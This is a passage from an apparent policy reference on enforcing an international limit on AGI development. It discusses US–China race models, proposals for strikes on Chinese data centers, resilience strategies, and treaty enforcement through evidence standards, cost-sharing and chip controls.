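
Other specialists disagree about the first conclusion. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) places Burdette and his colleagues at the low end of opinion and Hendrycks and his co-authors, who proposed mutual assured AI malfunction, at the high end. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) models the race between the United States and China as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperation would bring the most growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the contest less stable. The conditions for cooperation against the spread of AGI appear only when Root includes dangers common to both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

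That result depends heavily on the payoffs he assigns, as results from such models do, but it fits the disagreement over motive. Two governments that mainly fear each other will sabotage each other's programs with or without a treaty, and will enforce a common limit only if they also fear the technology.

### Strikes on Chinese data centers

*Superpowers and AGI*, published by CNAS on 27 August 2026, recommends a scenario exercise on the timing and methods of American action against a Chinese AGI program, better ways of tracking how close each country is to AGI, and diplomatic channels with China. These proposals are more modest than the headlines, which reported that its author, Jacob Stokes, a White House national security official under President Obama, wanted to bomb Chinese data centers.

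The body of the study does discuss strikes. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Stokes as saying that using missiles and bombs would be "the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk". He ranks this option behind sabotage by infiltrators or hackers, which might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He also doubts that AGI would automatically make a country dominant, because the country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at an acceptable cost. If he is right, a strike would prevent less harm than the more alarming forecasts imply, so the case for accepting its risks is weaker.

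China's reaction to talk of strikes on its data centers gives some idea of what a state would risk by carrying them out. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, compared such talk to terrorism and pointed out that both China and the United States have nuclear weapons. American planners could hardly assume that China was bluffing, even though a state newspaper has every reason to sound fierce.

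Stokes wants to keep China from getting AGI first while leaving the United States free to build it, so he was not describing treaty enforcement. China could use the same reasoning to justify bombing data centers in Virginia. A strike under MIRI's draft would enforce a limit that also applied to the striker, although a target that suspected the striker of cheating might not see the difference.

Another group of proposals is meant to make attacks pointless. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on the measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter whatever military capabilities a rival gains from AI. The strategy is meant to avoid a disaster during the AI race and leave decision-makers with as many options as possible,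 rather than to win the race or slow it. A state that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has much less to gain from preventing it by force.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise favors restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their existence even if it gained the power to do so. It argues that a modest increase in their confidence might be enough to keep them from attacking. Such a promise would be hard to make credible, because the power would outlast the government that made the promise.

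Burdette and Demelash also recommend dispersed, hardened and duplicated data centers, because an attack on them would achieve less. But the same measures would also protect a training run that a treaty forbids. A government should want AI programs to be hard to destroy if it mostly fears war, but easy to destroy if it mostly fears superintelligence. Frelinger and Mueller favor making them hard to destroy. Their strategy could help countries live with each other's AI systems, but it would do little about a system that nobody controls.

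### Enforcement without a volunteer

A treaty could reduce its dependence on a lone striker in several ways. Each leaves somebody with a bill.

| Measure | What it improves | Who still has to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed standards of evidence | Fewer mistaken strikes and fewer excuses for delay | Governments that supply inspectors and intelligence |
| Authorization in advance | Less condemnation of a justified strike | The striker, for the attack and any retaliation |
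| Shared costs | A striker that would otherwise stay at home may act | All contributing members |
| Withholding chips | A program slows down without an attack | Chip makers and the countries that host them |

Standards of evidence would help most with the unilateralist's curse. If members agreed beforehand on how much unexplained computing power counts as proof, ten governments would no longer judge the evidence separately, each with its own chance of error. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors could enter a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country. But the Council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so China and the United States could block inspections on their own territory. The two countries would also pay for the coalition's regular budget and provide much of its intelligence. This is fair as long as they value the agreement more than anyone else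 does, but it leaves the other members dependent on what the two choose to share.

Good evidence does not compel any state to act. In 2007 Israel and the United States had largely the same intelligence on Al Kibar, but only Israel attacked.

Authorizing a strike in advance reduces one part of the striker's losses. In the earlier example with six states, the likely striker needed a chance of success above 40%. If half of its losses came from sanctions and condemnation that the treaty removed, it would need only 20%. The lower threshold would be an improvement if the strike harmed nobody else. But if the strike did 20 units of harm to each of the other five states, the group as a whole would want the striker to wait for a chance above 60%. A standing permission would make it easier to carry out the strikes that hurt bystanders most.

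A safer version would require a vote but remove the veto, as the Iranian snapback clause did for sanctions. The penalty could take effect unless a majority of members voted to stop it within a few days. China and the United States would probably not accept such a rule for themselves, but they might accept it for everyone else, which would cover weak states and some protected ones.

To share the costs, the members who benefit would help pay the one that acts. They are more likely to agree to this when they sign the treaty than during a crisis, because at signing no government knows who will cheat or who will have to respond. They could finance a fund with a small charge on every advanced chip, which would be harder to evade than annual contributions because a handful of companies make the chips. The fund could replace a striker's interceptors or compensate a country in Kuwait's position. If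 it paid for all the harm, however, the striker would have no financial reason to avoid causing it. Making the striker pay part of the compensation would keep it careful but also make it less willing to act, and no way of dividing the compensation avoids that trade-off. Members also can't share the risk of nuclear retaliation by paying into a fund.

Of the ways to enforce a treaty, withholding chips comes closest to not needing one state to volunteer. Only a few governments control the supply of advanced chips, and each knows that the effort will fail if it keeps selling them. This puts them in the middle column of the first table in this reference, where taking part is the better choice. The loss is in sales rather than lives, and it falls mostly on the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands. If those three decided that the loss was too heavy, the other treaty members could compensate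 them for far less money than it would take to repair the damage from a war.

Chip controls work slowly, because a violator can keep using the chips it already has, and they work best on states that don't make their own. China makes its own, though less advanced ones, and the United States controls much of the rest of the supply. If either broke the agreement, the other could refuse to trade, secretly sabotage the violator's program or resume its own training. It could also threaten a strike, though carrying one out would probably do it more harm than good.
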